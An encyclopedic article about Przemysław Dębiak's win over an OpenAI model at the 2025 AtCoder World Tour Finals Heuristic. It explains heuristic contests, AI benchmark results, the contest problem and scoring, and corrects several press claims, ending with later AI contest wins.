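# Przemysław Dębiak's win over OpenAI's model at the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals Heuristic

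## Heuristic contests, and how AI stood in them before July 2025

On 16 July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as "Psyho", won the Heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. A model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, came second, ahead of the eleven other human finalists. OpenAI entered again in July 2026 and won easily, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

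AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs online programming contests, and the World Tour Finals are its yearly invitation-only championship. The finals have an Algorithm division and a Heuristic division, which test rather different skills. An algorithm contest sets several problems, each with an exactly correct answer. An easy one might supply a map of 200,000 roads and ask for the length of the shortest route between two towns. A program earns the points only if it prints the right number for every test map within the time limit. The 2024 Algorithm final gave contestants 300 minutes for five problems, worth between 700 and 2,000 points each (AtCoder, 2024). Dębiak considers the problems in the Algorithm finals extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

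A heuristic contest sets one problem whose best answer nobody knows. A heuristic is a method that tends to find good answers without guaranteeing the best one. In AHC006, held in November 2021 as part of AtCoder's regular open series, the AtCoder Heuristic Contest (AHC), the program receives 1,000 delivery orders on a grid, each with a pickup point and a drop-off point. It must choose 50 of them and plan a tour that starts and ends at the depot and reaches each pickup before the matching drop-off. Any tour that obeys these rules is valid, and shorter tours score better. A contestant can therefore submit a valid answer within minutes and spend the remaining hours shortening the tour, without knowing how much shorter it could be. There is usually still room for improvement when the contest ends. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who keep working on a problem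 afterward often surpass the best score reached during the contest.

The regular contests have a short format of about four hours and a long one of one to two weeks. AtCoder (2025) allowed ten hours for the Heuristic final, which is much closer to the short format.

### Why nobody computes the best answer

Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving any one of them would also yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, including many scheduling, packing and routing problems. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

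A contest program cannot check every possibility. For the delivery problem, Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^200. At a billion per second, trying them all would take about 10^191 seconds, and the universe is around 4 × 10^17 seconds old. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and specialists do solve some large routing problems exactly when they have enough machine time. But a contest program typically has only two to ten seconds per test case, and in AHC006 the limit was two.

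### How contestants work

Contestants start by submitting a simple program that produces any valid answer. AtCoder's servers run it on a hidden set of 50 to 300 test cases and return a score within moments. This provisional test determines the standings shown during the contest. AtCoder also provides a generator of practice cases and a visualizer that draws what the program did on a given case, so contestants do most of their measuring on their own computers. They then change the program, measure it again, and resubmit it if the change helped. In long contests, the final ranking comes from a system test, a larger set of new cases run after the contest closes, which guards against programs that happen to suit the provisional cases. In short contests, the provisional result is final.

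Much of the craft consists of adapting standard search methods to the problem at hand, and two of them turn up again and again.

Simulated annealing starts from a complete answer and changes it a little at a time. Suppose the current delivery tour has length 100. The program swaps two randomly chosen stops and measures the new tour. If the length falls to 97, it keeps the swap. A program that accepted only improvements would soon reach a tour that no single swap can shorten, although a very different tour may be far better. To avoid getting stuck there, annealing sometimes accepts a longer tour, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in length and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as its time runs out. If a swap raises the length to 103, the program keeps it about 74 percent of the time at T = 10 and about 5 percent at T = 1, so it explores widely at first and accepts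 fewer worse tours later.

The formula is easier for the contestant than deciding which small changes the program may try, how fast to lower the temperature, and how to score a change with little computation. Swapping two stops affects at most four legs of the tour, so a program that recomputes only those legs can try many more swaps in two seconds than one that adds up the whole route each time.

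Beam search builds an answer step by step, keeping several partial answers at each step. For example, a cart might make 50 moves on a grid, in any of four directions, collecting coins on the way. There are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of moves. A beam search of width 100 extends each of its 100 best partial paths in all four directions, ranks the 400 results and keeps the top 100. Over 50 moves, it examines at most 20,000 partial paths. Even a width of two can help. If a step east earns three coins and a step north earns two, a program that always takes the best immediate step sends the cart east, where it may reach an empty corner. A beam search of width two also keeps the northern path, which can take the lead two steps later if there are more coins further north. The result depends on how the program ranks partial paths. If it counts only the coins collected, it can discard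 a path that has few coins but is next to a large pile.

Imajuku and colleagues observe that the choice of overall strategy "matters enormously" in this field, and that once the strategy is right, implementation details, parameter settings and small gains in speed can still change the result dramatically. A language model is well suited to this refinement because it can write a variant of a program in a minute or so, test it on hundreds of cases and move on to the next, without tiring over a long contest. Finding the strategy looked more like a human strength. In the delivery problem, for instance, a program could search over complete tours, or it could search only over which 50 orders to take and use a quick rule to choose the route. Tuning cannot make up for a poor choice between these approaches. Contestants often find the better one by watching the visualizer and noticing what good answers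 have in common.

### What AI systems could do by May 2025

The best evidence from before the final comes from ALE-Bench, a benchmark that the Japanese AI company Sakana AI built with AtCoder. It contains 40 AHC problems from the 49 rated contests that AtCoder had run by 1 May 2025. Each contest typically drew about 1,000 people, so the benchmark has a large record of human results on the same tasks, which most tests of AI lack. An AI system reads the problem, writes a program, tries it on practice cases and submits it for a hidden evaluation. The benchmark software then calculates the rank the program would have earned in the original contest and converts it into a "performance", a number on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. The main measure is the average performance over all the problems.

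Imajuku and colleagues tested up to 22 models this way. In the simplest setting, a model wrote one program and could try again only if the program failed to run properly. In another, it had four hours to improve its program and received new scores after each attempt. The averages below cover either the full set of problems or a "lite" selection of ten. The last system, ALE-Agent, is Sakana AI's own.

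| System | Setting | Problems | Short contests | Long contests | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (high) | one program | 40 | 1,116 | 946 | 1,044 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini (high) | one program | 40 | 866 | 808 | 841 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini (high) | four hours of refinement | 40 | 1,677 | 1,307 | 1,520 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini (high) | four hours of refinement | 10 | 1,449 | 1,373 | 1,411 |
| ALE-Agent | four hours | 10 | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 |
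| Average human contestant | original contest | – | 1,252 | 1,257 | 1,260 |

When each model wrote only one program, all of them performed worse than the average human contestant. With four hours of trial and error, o4-mini gained nearly 700 points and moved into the top 22.3 percent of people by average performance.

By AtCoder's official rating, the same model would have ranked even higher, in the top 11.8 percent, but Imajuku and colleagues warn against relying on that figure. AtCoder designed the rating to encourage risk-taking, so a few brilliant results raise it a lot and poor ones barely lower it. They compared o4-mini with people of about the same rating. The model reached a performance of 2,400, a very strong result, on 5 percent of problems, against 4 percent for the people. It reached the more ordinary level of 1,600 on only 32.5 percent, against 56.2 percent for the people. Its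 good results were concentrated on problems that suit simulated annealing.

Its weaker showing in the long contests is harder to interpret. The human entrants had one to two weeks for those problems and the models had four hours, so the shorter time may explain some of the gap. In most of the experiments, the models also worked from text alone, without the pictures that human contestants rely on. Imajuku and colleagues attributed the difference between short and long contests to the number of programs the model could write. In four hours o4-mini produced more than 100, which can give it a large advantage over a person who has time to explore only a few approaches, but people with two weeks devise more sophisticated solutions that were hard for the models to match. They concluded that the leading systems of the day generally performed at the level of novice to intermediate humans.

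Sakana AI built ALE-Agent to get better results from an existing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company added advice on standard techniques, including annealing and beam search, to the model's instructions and combined this with a search over programs. The agent kept many candidates, asked the model for several revisions of each promising one, and continued from the best, writing about 1,000 programs per problem. The advice alone raised the average on the ten lite problems from 1,167 to 1,264. Adding the search raised it to 1,879, inside the top 6.8 percent of human contestants, and accounted for nearly all the improvement. This cost about $100 per problem. The agent remained some 800 points weaker in long contests than in short ones.

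With AtCoder's permission, the agent also entered two live contests. It finished 154th in AHC046 and 21st among more than 1,000 people in AHC047, a four-hour contest on 18 May 2025. In AHC047 it found a quick way to estimate scores with the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, and then widened the range of changes that its annealing program tried, which moved it up from 82nd place. Sakana AI estimated that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in four hours, and that current AI could make about 100 revisions. The company also reported that the agent sometimes could not fix its own bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, and kept polishing parts that hardly affected the score. The agent also did badly when finding a good algorithm required watching how a program behaves and reasoning about it.

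Live results are stronger evidence than replays of old problems because nobody can have trained on the answers, but two contests are a small sample and the placings were far apart. (The agent later won AHC058 outright.) These results also didn't measure the system OpenAI brought to Tokyo, which Understanding AI reported was an internal model with training aimed at reasoning. They did suggest that an AI entry would do best on a fairly short problem that rewards annealing and fast tuning, and that it could also place poorly.

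### The finalists, and Dębiak

OpenAI's model would face a much stronger group in the final than the usual thousand contestants. For the 2025 final, AtCoder invited the twelve people who had collected the most points in the designated AHCs of 2024. First place in a contest earned 100 points, second 75, third 60, tenth 26 and thirtieth 1. On that scale, ALE-Agent's 21st place would have been worth 10 points. The second-ranked qualifier for the following year's final, profiled in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English*, had 374.5 points, which requires several finishes at or near the top within one year. Qualifiers for 2025 also had to come to Tokyo in person, and anyone who could not gave up the seat to the next in line.

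Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, was on the list of twelve contestants that AtCoder (2025) published the day before the contest. He had been winning programming competitions for nearly two decades. He studied computer science at the University of Warsaw, which lists among his student results that he won Microsoft's Imagine Cup in 2007 and the TopCoder Open in 2008, and reached the Google Code Jam final in 2006. TopCoder is an older American contest platform that calls its heuristic contests "marathon" matches. Dębiak won its yearly marathon championship at least four times, the number given in Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10 hour marathon*. Such contests can be close. In the 2022 final, Dębiak led a field of twelve after 24 hours with 78.55 points to the runner-up's 77.94, according to the standings kept by CPHOF, an archive of competition results. He had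 earlier worked as an engineer at OpenAI, where he helped develop OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing the video game Dota 2.

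## The ten-hour final of 16 July 2025

At 9 a.m. Tokyo time, AtCoder gave the finalists and OpenAI's model a problem called *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. The task was to move robots around a grid with as few commands as possible.

### The problem

The grid is 30 by 30 cells. Between 10 and 100 robots stand on it, each on its own cell and with its own destination. Some grids are otherwise empty, and others already contain one or two straight walls, usually 10 to 20 cells long. AtCoder generates these layouts at random. A program has two seconds to read a layout and print a complete plan.

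The program first divides the robots into groups of any size and may add any number of walls between neighboring cells, neither of which it can change once the robots start to move. Adding walls does not count as an operation. The program then issues commands, each of which moves either one robot or every robot in a group one cell up, down, left or right. Each command counts as one operation, however many robots it moves. A robot stays where it is if a wall or another robot is in the way. Within a group, the robots furthest ahead move first, so a line of them can advance together. A robot must be on its destination at the end to count as having arrived.

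Suppose robot A has to move three cells to the right and robot B, in another row, has to move five. Moving them one at a time takes 8 operations. If the program groups them and adds a wall just beyond A's destination, 5 group commands are enough, because the wall stops A after three cells while B continues. Two robots don't need the wall, since 3 group commands followed by 2 individual ones for B also make 5 operations. The wall saves operations when robot C, in a third row, joins the group and also has to move five cells. Then 5 group commands still move all three robots to their destinations, whereas the program would need 7 operations without the wall.

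The same wall can also block other robots. If robot D starts in A's row and has a destination on the far side of the wall, it must step into a neighboring row and back, which adds at least two operations. Putting D in A's group may leave it stuck behind A once A has parked. Giving D its own group avoids that, but then each of D's steps is a separate operation. If A also has to go down two rows, a program that sends it down first needs the wall in a different row. A contestant therefore can't settle the walls, groups and routes one after another, because each choice affects how well the others work.

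Walls can go in 1,740 places, which gives about 10^524 possible layouts, not counting the choice of groups and commands. Simulated annealing is also harder to apply here than in the delivery problem of AHC006, because a small change takes more work to score. One extra wall can stop a robot a cell earlier than before. Every later group command then moves it from a different cell, and it may block robots that used to get past. The program has to replay much of the plan to find out whether the wall helped.

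Two random cells on this grid are about 20 steps apart on average, so a program that moves 100 robots one by one needs roughly 2,000 operations. A plan that gets every robot to its destination needs at least as many operations as the longest single trip, which is at most 58 steps if no walls force a detour. Contestants tried to reduce the number of operations from the first figure toward the second.

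AtCoder's visualizer for this problem draws a line from each robot to its destination, shows the added walls in gray and can color the robots by group. Its web version also let contestants move the robots by hand before writing any code.

Some press accounts made the task sound much simpler than it was. *Human programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) described it as plotting one robot's path across the grid, a problem that standard methods solve exactly in a fraction of a second. *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)'* (Galka Reczko, 2025) said that the contestants had to improve a given piece of code.

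### How AtCoder scored the plans

On each test case, a plan earns an absolute score of

T + 100 · Σd_k

where T is the number of operations and d_k is the distance, in rows plus columns, between the final position of robot k and its destination. Lower is better. Leaving a robot short of its destination is expensive. A plan with 400 operations that leaves one robot two cells away scores 400 + 200 = 600. Two more individual commands, if nothing blocks the robot, bring the score down to 402.

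AtCoder then compares this with the lowest absolute score that any competitor achieved on the same case:

relative score = round(10^9 × MIN / YOUR)

If the best score on the case is 360, the finished plan earns about 896 million points and the unfinished one 600 million. The best plan always earns one billion. A program that prints an invalid plan or runs out of time gets no points for that case.

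This formula gives a case with 10 robots the same weight as one with 100. If AtCoder had simply added up the operations, the crowded grids would have decided the contest. A contestant's score can also fall without the contestant doing anything. If a rival lowers the best score on the case above from 360 to 320, the plan with 402 operations drops from 896 million points to 796 million. AtCoder recalculated all the relative scores after each new submission and counted only each competitor's latest working program.

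The provisional test used 50 cases and the system test used 2,000. Before the contest ended, AtCoder published a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that determined the 2,000 cases and promised to release the file afterward. Anyone could then check that the organizers had not picked the cases after seeing the programs, a useful safeguard because the contest's sponsor had also entered a competitor.

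### The course of the day

The contest ran from 09:00 to 19:00, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). The most detailed timeline is in lin james's *Humanity's Final Glory?* (2025), a post on the blog of a company that sells access to AI models. It gives no source for its times, so they are approximate at best.

By this account, the model took first place about 15 minutes after the start and held it for seven hours. Dębiak passed it at around 16:00. The model retook the lead with about an hour left, and Dębiak overtook it for the last time 46 minutes before the end. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* gives the same order of events but describes the model's first loss of the lead as brief, whereas by lin james's times it lasted about two hours.

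The model's early lead is not surprising, since a language model can write a first program while a person may still be studying the visualizer. Its recovery late in the day is more impressive, because by then the best heuristic programmers in the world had been improving their programs for eight or nine hours. After Dębiak overtook it for the last time, the model had time for about nine more submissions but did not regain the lead.

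Dębiak followed the model's score as he worked. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that being close to the model's score pushed him to give everything. He had slept only about ten hours in three days. It is unclear whether the model could also follow the standings.

All these lead changes were in scores from the 50 provisional cases. With so few cases, luck can decide which of two nearly equal programs is ahead, so the exact times of the changes matter less than the fact that the contest was close and Dębiak led at the end.

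### The final scores

Dębiak's final score was 1,812,272,558,909 points and the model's was 1,654,675,725,406, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The maximum was 2 trillion, a billion for each of the 2,000 cases. Dębiak earned about 90.6% of the available points, and the model about 82.7%.

Dębiak finished about 188 billion points short of a perfect score, so other programs must have beaten his on at least 188 of the 2,000 cases, and probably on many more. The totals don't show how many of those better plans came from the model.

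The widely reported margin of 9.5 percent is the ratio of the two totals. It does not mean that Dębiak's robots needed 9.5 percent fewer moves. If each program had earned exactly its average on every case, Dębiak's plans would have had about 10 percent more operations than the best ones, the model's about 21 percent more, and Dębiak's about 8.7 percent fewer than the model's. But relative scores vary from case to case, and then the totals reveal very little about the number of moves. An invented contest with two programs and two test cases makes this clear:

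| | Program A: operations | Program B: operations | Program A: relative score | Program B: relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with few robots | 100 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Grid with many robots | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Program A wins by 20 percent although it uses more operations in total.

On the evening of the contest, Dębiak led by 5.5 percent. He wrote on X that the results were still provisional but that his lead "should be big enough". The next day he reported that it had grown to 9.5 percent.

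Chance is the simplest of several possible causes of such a change. If the gap between the two relative scores varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap would have a standard error of about 0.014 over 50 cases and about 0.002 over 2,000. A lead of 5.5 percent corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.045, or about three standard errors over 50 cases. On this assumption, Dębiak had good reason for confidence, but the exact size of his lead was quite uncertain. The final gap of 0.079 is far too large to be explained by the choice of test cases.

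The model's program may also have happened to suit the provisional cases, or it may have exceeded the time limit in the system test. AtCoder had warned that programs run several percent slower in that test, because its servers run so many at once, and a program that used nearly the full two seconds could go over the limit. If that happened to the model's program on about 75 of the 2,000 cases, it would alone account for the larger margin. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

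The reports also disagree about how many people the model beat. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* says it beat ten of the eleven humans in a field of twelve. Galka Reczko also implies eleven humans, writing that Dębiak had eleven opponents including the model. Tom's Hardware counts twelve humans plus the model, and AtCoder's list from the day before names twelve people. Unless someone dropped out overnight, all twelve competed and the model beat eleven of them. The lower count may come from including the model among the twelve places.

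The humans also had their own official contest, and AtCoder posted detailed standings both with and without OpenAI's entry. It needed both because adding a competitor can lower the best score on a case, which lowers everyone else's points. First prize was 500,000 yen, about €2,900.

### The two programs

The reason Dębiak's program was better is harder to establish. AtCoder's results page has no editorial, the write-up in which organizers explain good approaches to a problem. Tom's Hardware credits Dębiak with using shortcuts and educated guesses instead of brute-force calculation, but every program in a heuristic contest does this, including the model's. In the remarks Tom's Hardware quotes, Yoichi Iwata, the contest's administrator, contrasted the model's raw optimization with human creativity but gave no details of either program.

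The missing details matter because Dębiak could have won in at least two quite different ways, and the scores are compatible with either. He may have found a better overall strategy, such as a way of using walls to sort one large group of robots before finishing with individual commands. Or both programs may have followed much the same plan, and his may have searched faster or had better settings. A better strategy would support the view from before the final that people are better at finding strategies and models at refining them. A faster search or better settings would count against that view, since Dębiak would then have beaten the model at the kind of work that suits it best.

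### Conditions for the humans and the model

According to The Decoder, the model worked for ten hours without human help and under the same rules as the human contestants. Everyone had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, which limited each contestant to about 120. This hardly restricts a person, and it restricts a model only slightly more because AtCoder also provided the generator of practice cases. With enough computing power, a model can write and test thousands of programs privately and submit only the most promising. Sakana AI's ALE-Agent had worked in roughly this way, but it is unknown whether OpenAI's entry did the same.

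heise online reports that all participants worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. This was true of the judging, in which AtCoder ran every submitted program with the same two-second limit and the same 1,024 mebibytes of memory. It can hardly have been true of the writing. Dębiak wrote his program in Visual Studio Code, an ordinary code editor, with basic autocomplete. A leading language model needs far more computing power than a contestant's machine has, so OpenAI almost certainly ran its entry in a data center. AtCoder's rules for the final contain nothing about hardware, and how much computing the model used in those ten hours is unknown. OpenAI could have spent many times ALE-Agent's $100 per problem without breaking any published rule.

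The contest gave both sides the same time limit and judged their programs in the same way, but not equal resources for writing those programs. That makes Dębiak's win more remarkable and the model's second place harder to interpret, because a company can buy more computing power, while a finalist has to work alone.

It is also unclear what help the humans could use. Tom's Hardware writes that they could not use external libraries or documentation. Stanislaw Eysmont, a friend of Dębiak's, told Galka Reczko that there were "no prompts", which suggests that they had no chatbots either. AtCoder's pages do not confirm this. At the time, AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) allowed some AI assistance in the company's regular contests but prohibited the automated mass production of programs. It is uncertain whether the same policy applied in Tokyo. Dębiak himself chose to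 use basic autocomplete, so his win was not the work of another AI system.

OpenAI competed under the account name OpenAIAHC and did not reveal which model it was using, The Decoder reported. heise online calls the model comparable to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released that spring. This comparison may come from an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Government Technology, who said that models like o3 rank among the top 100 in coding and math contests and that, as far as OpenAI knew, this was the first top-three place in a major one. The spokesperson did not identify o3 as the entry. Understanding AI is more specific, describing an internal model with training aimed at reasoning. Galka Reczko's article says Dębiak beat ChatGPT, but it also describes OpenAI's entry as specially prepared.

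In ALE-Bench, o3 had performed below the average human contestant when it could write only one program. OpenAI's model did much better in the final, placing second. The improvement could have come from a stronger model, ten hours of trial and error with a great deal of computing power, or both. Without knowing the model or its computing budget, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

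## What Dębiak, AtCoder, OpenAI and the press said

### Dębiak

On the evening of 16 July 2025, while the results were still provisional, Dębiak wrote on X, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)" He added that he was completely exhausted and "barely alive". The next day, when the result was official, he wrote in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces, "Honestly, the hype feels kind of bizarre." He said he had never expected so many people to be interested in programming contests.

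The only forecast in these posts is "for now", which has no date. In interviews after the contest, Dębiak said he thought the best humans still reasoned better than AI on complex problems, but that on a different problem the AI could easily have won with the humans far behind. When an interviewer asked whether he might be the last human winner, he answered, "That's probable." He could consistently believe that people are still ahead at one kind of thinking and expect them to lose the next contest. But "last human winner" was the interviewer's phrase, and Dębiak didn't specify in his answer which contests he had in mind.

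Dębiak also published an analysis of the contest and his solution. In *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, the Korean journalist 홍 (2026) reports that Dębiak warned against drawing a firm conclusion from a single contest and said that one of AI's strengths is that it can try changes in many directions at once.

The analysis also explains how his program worked. Dębiak thought a program that designed the groups, routes and walls in full detail would be too hard to write in ten hours. So he put the robots into one group, sent it along a set route, and had the program improve the result by changing the walls. Robots that had not reached their destinations by the end of the route then moved individually.

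This removes much of the difficulty of the problem. With one group and a set route, the program mainly has to decide where the walls go, and it can judge each new layout by replaying the route and measuring how far the robots end up from their destinations. In an invented example, a route of 150 group commands leaves 100 robots an average of two steps from their destinations. If nothing blocks them, another 200 individual commands finish the job, for a total of 350 operations, compared with roughly 2,000 for moving every robot separately. Dębiak said he also prefers simple solutions because he can test and revise them quickly, and he loses less time if the idea turns out to be bad.

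Dębiak's program relied on a strong strategic choice. OpenAI has not explained what its model's program did, so it is unclear whether that choice decided the contest.

Dębiak told the Polish news agency PAP that he works by intuition, which he attributed to years of solving problems. He recalled that other contestants in Tokyo filled several sheets with calculations, while he had a single sheet with a few doodles. Hong writes that Dębiak also expected people to keep defining what software should do even if AI came to write all the code, and that he thought working out how to use AI wisely was more useful than trying to stop it.

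### AtCoder and OpenAI

Before the event, AtCoder announced a special exhibition match titled "Humans vs AI" and disclosed that OpenAI would both sponsor the event and compete in it. In its message on the AtCoder contest page, OpenAI praised the programming community and wished all participants luck, but did not mention that one of them was its model.

Afterward Yoichi Iwata, the contest's administrator, said that he had expected a human to win and that the model had fallen short of human creativity. Tom's Hardware wrote, without citing anyone, that people had widely expected the model to dominate. The earlier evidence favored Iwata's view, since ALE-Agent's 21st place that spring had come against a much weaker field. His remark about creativity is harder to check, because he doesn't identify any idea that the model missed in his published comments. He could presumably read both programs,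 though, and Dębiak's simplification is a good example of a creative idea.

AtCoder also had something to gain from this reading. Its business depends on people entering programming contests, and a close human victory gives them a reason to keep entering and makes a rematch attractive. For the next final, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* echoed Dębiak's phrase by offering a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen, on top of the first prize of one million yen, to anyone who beat the AI and finished first.

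OpenAI called its second place a milestone, according to heise online. Its spokesperson claimed a first top-three finish only for "premier" contests, and only "as far as we know". PC Gamer's *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)' says former OpenAI employee* (2025) quotes the full statement from the technology site Ars Technica. The spokesperson also said that such events test how well models plan over long periods and improve their solutions through trial and error, "just like a human would".

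PC Gamer objects that two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one of the world's hardest math competitions, although neither had officially entered. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because about one Olympiad contestant in six wins silver, and most of them finish far below second place. But the claim depends on what counts as "premier", and OpenAI chose both that word and the cutoff at third place after it knew the result. A top-three finish in a field of twelve exceptional programmers is impressive, but it isn't the same achievement as a top-three finish among a thousand entrants.

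OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Dębiak on X the same day, writing "good job psyho". OpenAI had little to lose from the exhibition, since a win would have been a historic first and second place still gave it a strong result to publicize.

### "Beat ChatGPT"

Galka Reczko, writing for Euronews, called Dębiak "the only human in the world to beat ChatGPT" in this competition. A photo caption in the same article described him as the only man ever to have beaten it, without limiting the claim to this competition.

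OpenAI's entry in Tokyo was an unnamed model that heise online describes as specially adapted, not the ChatGPT product that anyone can use. In ALE-Bench, o3, which ChatGPT users could choose that summer, had done worse than the average human contestant when it wrote a program in one attempt. Saying that Dębiak beat ChatGPT is therefore misleading, because it suggests that an ordinary chatbot came second to the best heuristic programmer in the world.

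The story changed further as other outlets repeated it. Galka Reczko quotes Dębiak's friend Stanislaw Eysmont as saying that Dębiak was happy to have beaten OpenAI, "where he used to work". Two days later, LiFO's *Humanity won* (2025), a Greek article based on the Euronews report, had Eysmont say that Dębiak enjoyed "outperforming a system he helped create". Modrzejewski, in *Pole wins world’s most competitive coding tournament*, went further, crediting Dębiak with contributing to the foundations of ChatGPT and saying that he had faced the AI he once helped teach to think. At OpenAI, Dębiak had helped build OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2 by playing against itself. It was not a language model and did not write programs.

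PC Gamer reported a belief that this was the first time an AI model had competed directly against human programmers in a coding contest, but Sakana AI's agent had entered two of AtCoder's regular contests that spring. The headline summary at heise online, that a programmer had defeated an AI from OpenAI "for the first time", misidentifies what was new. People had been comfortably ahead of AI in these contests, and in Tokyo only one of them stayed ahead.

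### "The world championship of coding"

Tom's Hardware called the event the "World Coding Championship", and Euronews called the winner "the world's best programmer". AtCoder described the 2026 finals more narrowly, as a way "to crown the world champion of AtCoder players". Only results in AtCoder's contests count toward an invitation, so even a brilliant programmer who doesn't enter them can't qualify. For the same reason, Galka Reczko is wrong to say that the finalists are the twelve highest-rated programmers in the world.

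Dębiak won the Heuristic title, one of two at the World Tour Finals. AtCoder held the Algorithm final at noon the next day. Neither division tests whether someone can maintain a large piece of software or work out what its users need.

The description is close to the truth for heuristic programming, though. Modrzejewski notes that many regard the final as the successor to TopCoder's marathon championships. "World champion in AtCoder's heuristic contests" would have been accurate, and Dębiak had a good claim to be the best heuristic programmer in the world.

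### "The last human winner"

Tom's Hardware said in its headline that Dębiak "might be the last human winner", but its article offers little support for this. Its main evidence of AI's progress comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which put AI's success rate on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, at 4.4 percent in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. In SWE-bench, a system has to fix reported faults in existing software, and each fix either passes the tests or fails. The benchmark doesn't measure how well a system invents a strategy for a problem with no known best answer. Tom's Hardware also concludes that creativity, endurance and intuition remain human strengths, which doesn't support its headline.

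Women in Tech Summit's *Psyho* later used the label without the "might", billing Dębiak as "Humanity's Last Programmer" for a conference in Warsaw in June 2026, presumably as a joke.

Taken literally, the claim failed within about a day. AtCoder invited twelve people to the Algorithm final on 17 July, and one of them won. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in that division, according to Understanding AI. AtCoder also names a human champion in its official standings, whatever an exhibition entry scores. The claim makes sense only if it is about people beating the strongest AI systems in contests where those systems compete, and much still depends on which contests it covers.

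The narrowest version is that no human would again outscore the AI in this yearly Heuristic final. In July 2025 this was a reasonable prediction. OpenAI's model had led for most of the day and had beaten all but one of the finalists. The company had a year to improve it and could buy more computing power, while a finalist who had practiced for twenty years was unlikely to improve nearly as much. But AtCoder could choose a problem or format that suited people better, and AI systems had done noticeably worse in long contests than in short ones. OpenAI also might not have returned, though it did return in 2026 and won.

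For the claim to hold for every heuristic contest, an AI system would have to enter and win each one, including those that last two weeks. No AI had won any of AtCoder's open contests by July 2025. The first known AI win came later, in AHC058, where Sakana AI's agent finished ahead of 804 people. AtCoder's rules also allowed contestants some help from AI, and if a person won with such help, it would be unclear whether to call that a human win.

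The broadest version covers programming contests in general, for which the Tokyo result was weak evidence. Algorithm contests demand exact answers, so a model can't earn most of the points with a decent program and then spend hours improving it. OpenAI's spokesperson claimed only that models like o3 ranked among the top 100 in coding and math contests, which left many people ahead of them. Signs of rapid progress in exact reasoning, such as DeepMind's math results, had already appeared, and more soon followed. Willison (2025) records that an AI system solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest that September. In July, the math results were better evidence that this would happen than Dębiak's win was.

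### One problem on one day

The system test leaves almost no doubt that Dębiak's program was better than the model's on this problem, but it can't show how Dębiak and the model would have compared on another. The final had only one problem, and the same AI system can perform very differently from one problem to the next, as ALE-Agent did in its two live contests that spring.

Suppose that before the contest someone thought it equally likely that Dębiak would beat the model on 70 percent of such problems or on 30 percent. After one win, the probability of the first possibility rises from 50 to 70 percent, which still leaves a 30 percent chance that the model is the stronger competitor overall. The margin adds some information, though a large one may only mean that the problem suited Dębiak's approach unusually well.

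The human side also had more chances to win, with twelve entrants against OpenAI's one. If all thirteen had been equally good, the model would have had about an 8 percent chance of finishing first and about a 15 percent chance of finishing in the top two. Its second place therefore suggests that it was better than a typical finalist at this problem.

Modrzejewski drew the opposite conclusion, writing that Dębiak's victory "proved" that AI still lagged behind the human mind in ingenuity, adaptability and intuition. But the model beat the other finalists, which by the same reasoning would prove that AI was ahead.

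## The AI wins that followed, and the 2026 rematch

On 14 December 2025, five months after the Tokyo final, Sakana AI's ALE-Agent won AHC058, a four-hour contest that 804 people entered. According to Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest*, this was the first known case of an AI agent winning a major optimization contest in real time.

### ALE-Agent in AHC058

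The problem in AHC058 was to plan 500 steps of production. Some machines make apples, others build the machines that make apples, and the program chooses which machines to upgrade and in what order. The best choice depends on how many steps remain. In a simplified version, a machine that makes one apple per step produces 500 apples over 500 steps. A machine that builds one such apple machine per step leads to 124,750 apples, because each new machine keeps producing until the end. With only two steps left, the first machine would make two apples and the second would lead to only one.

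ALE-Agent used two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It called them 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute. The agent had the models write several programs at once, tested them, summarized the lessons and used the summaries when it asked for the next programs. One summary compared the growth of production to compound interest. The agent submitted nothing for two hours and then went straight into first place. After a close race with a Japanese contestant who competes as yosupo, it took the lead for good about two and a half hours into the contest.

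The winning run cost about $1,300, including roughly $1,000 in model fees. That was about thirteen times the agent's cost per problem in Sakana AI's tests that spring, which was about $100, and the run also used newer models. The company has not established which part of the design mattered most.

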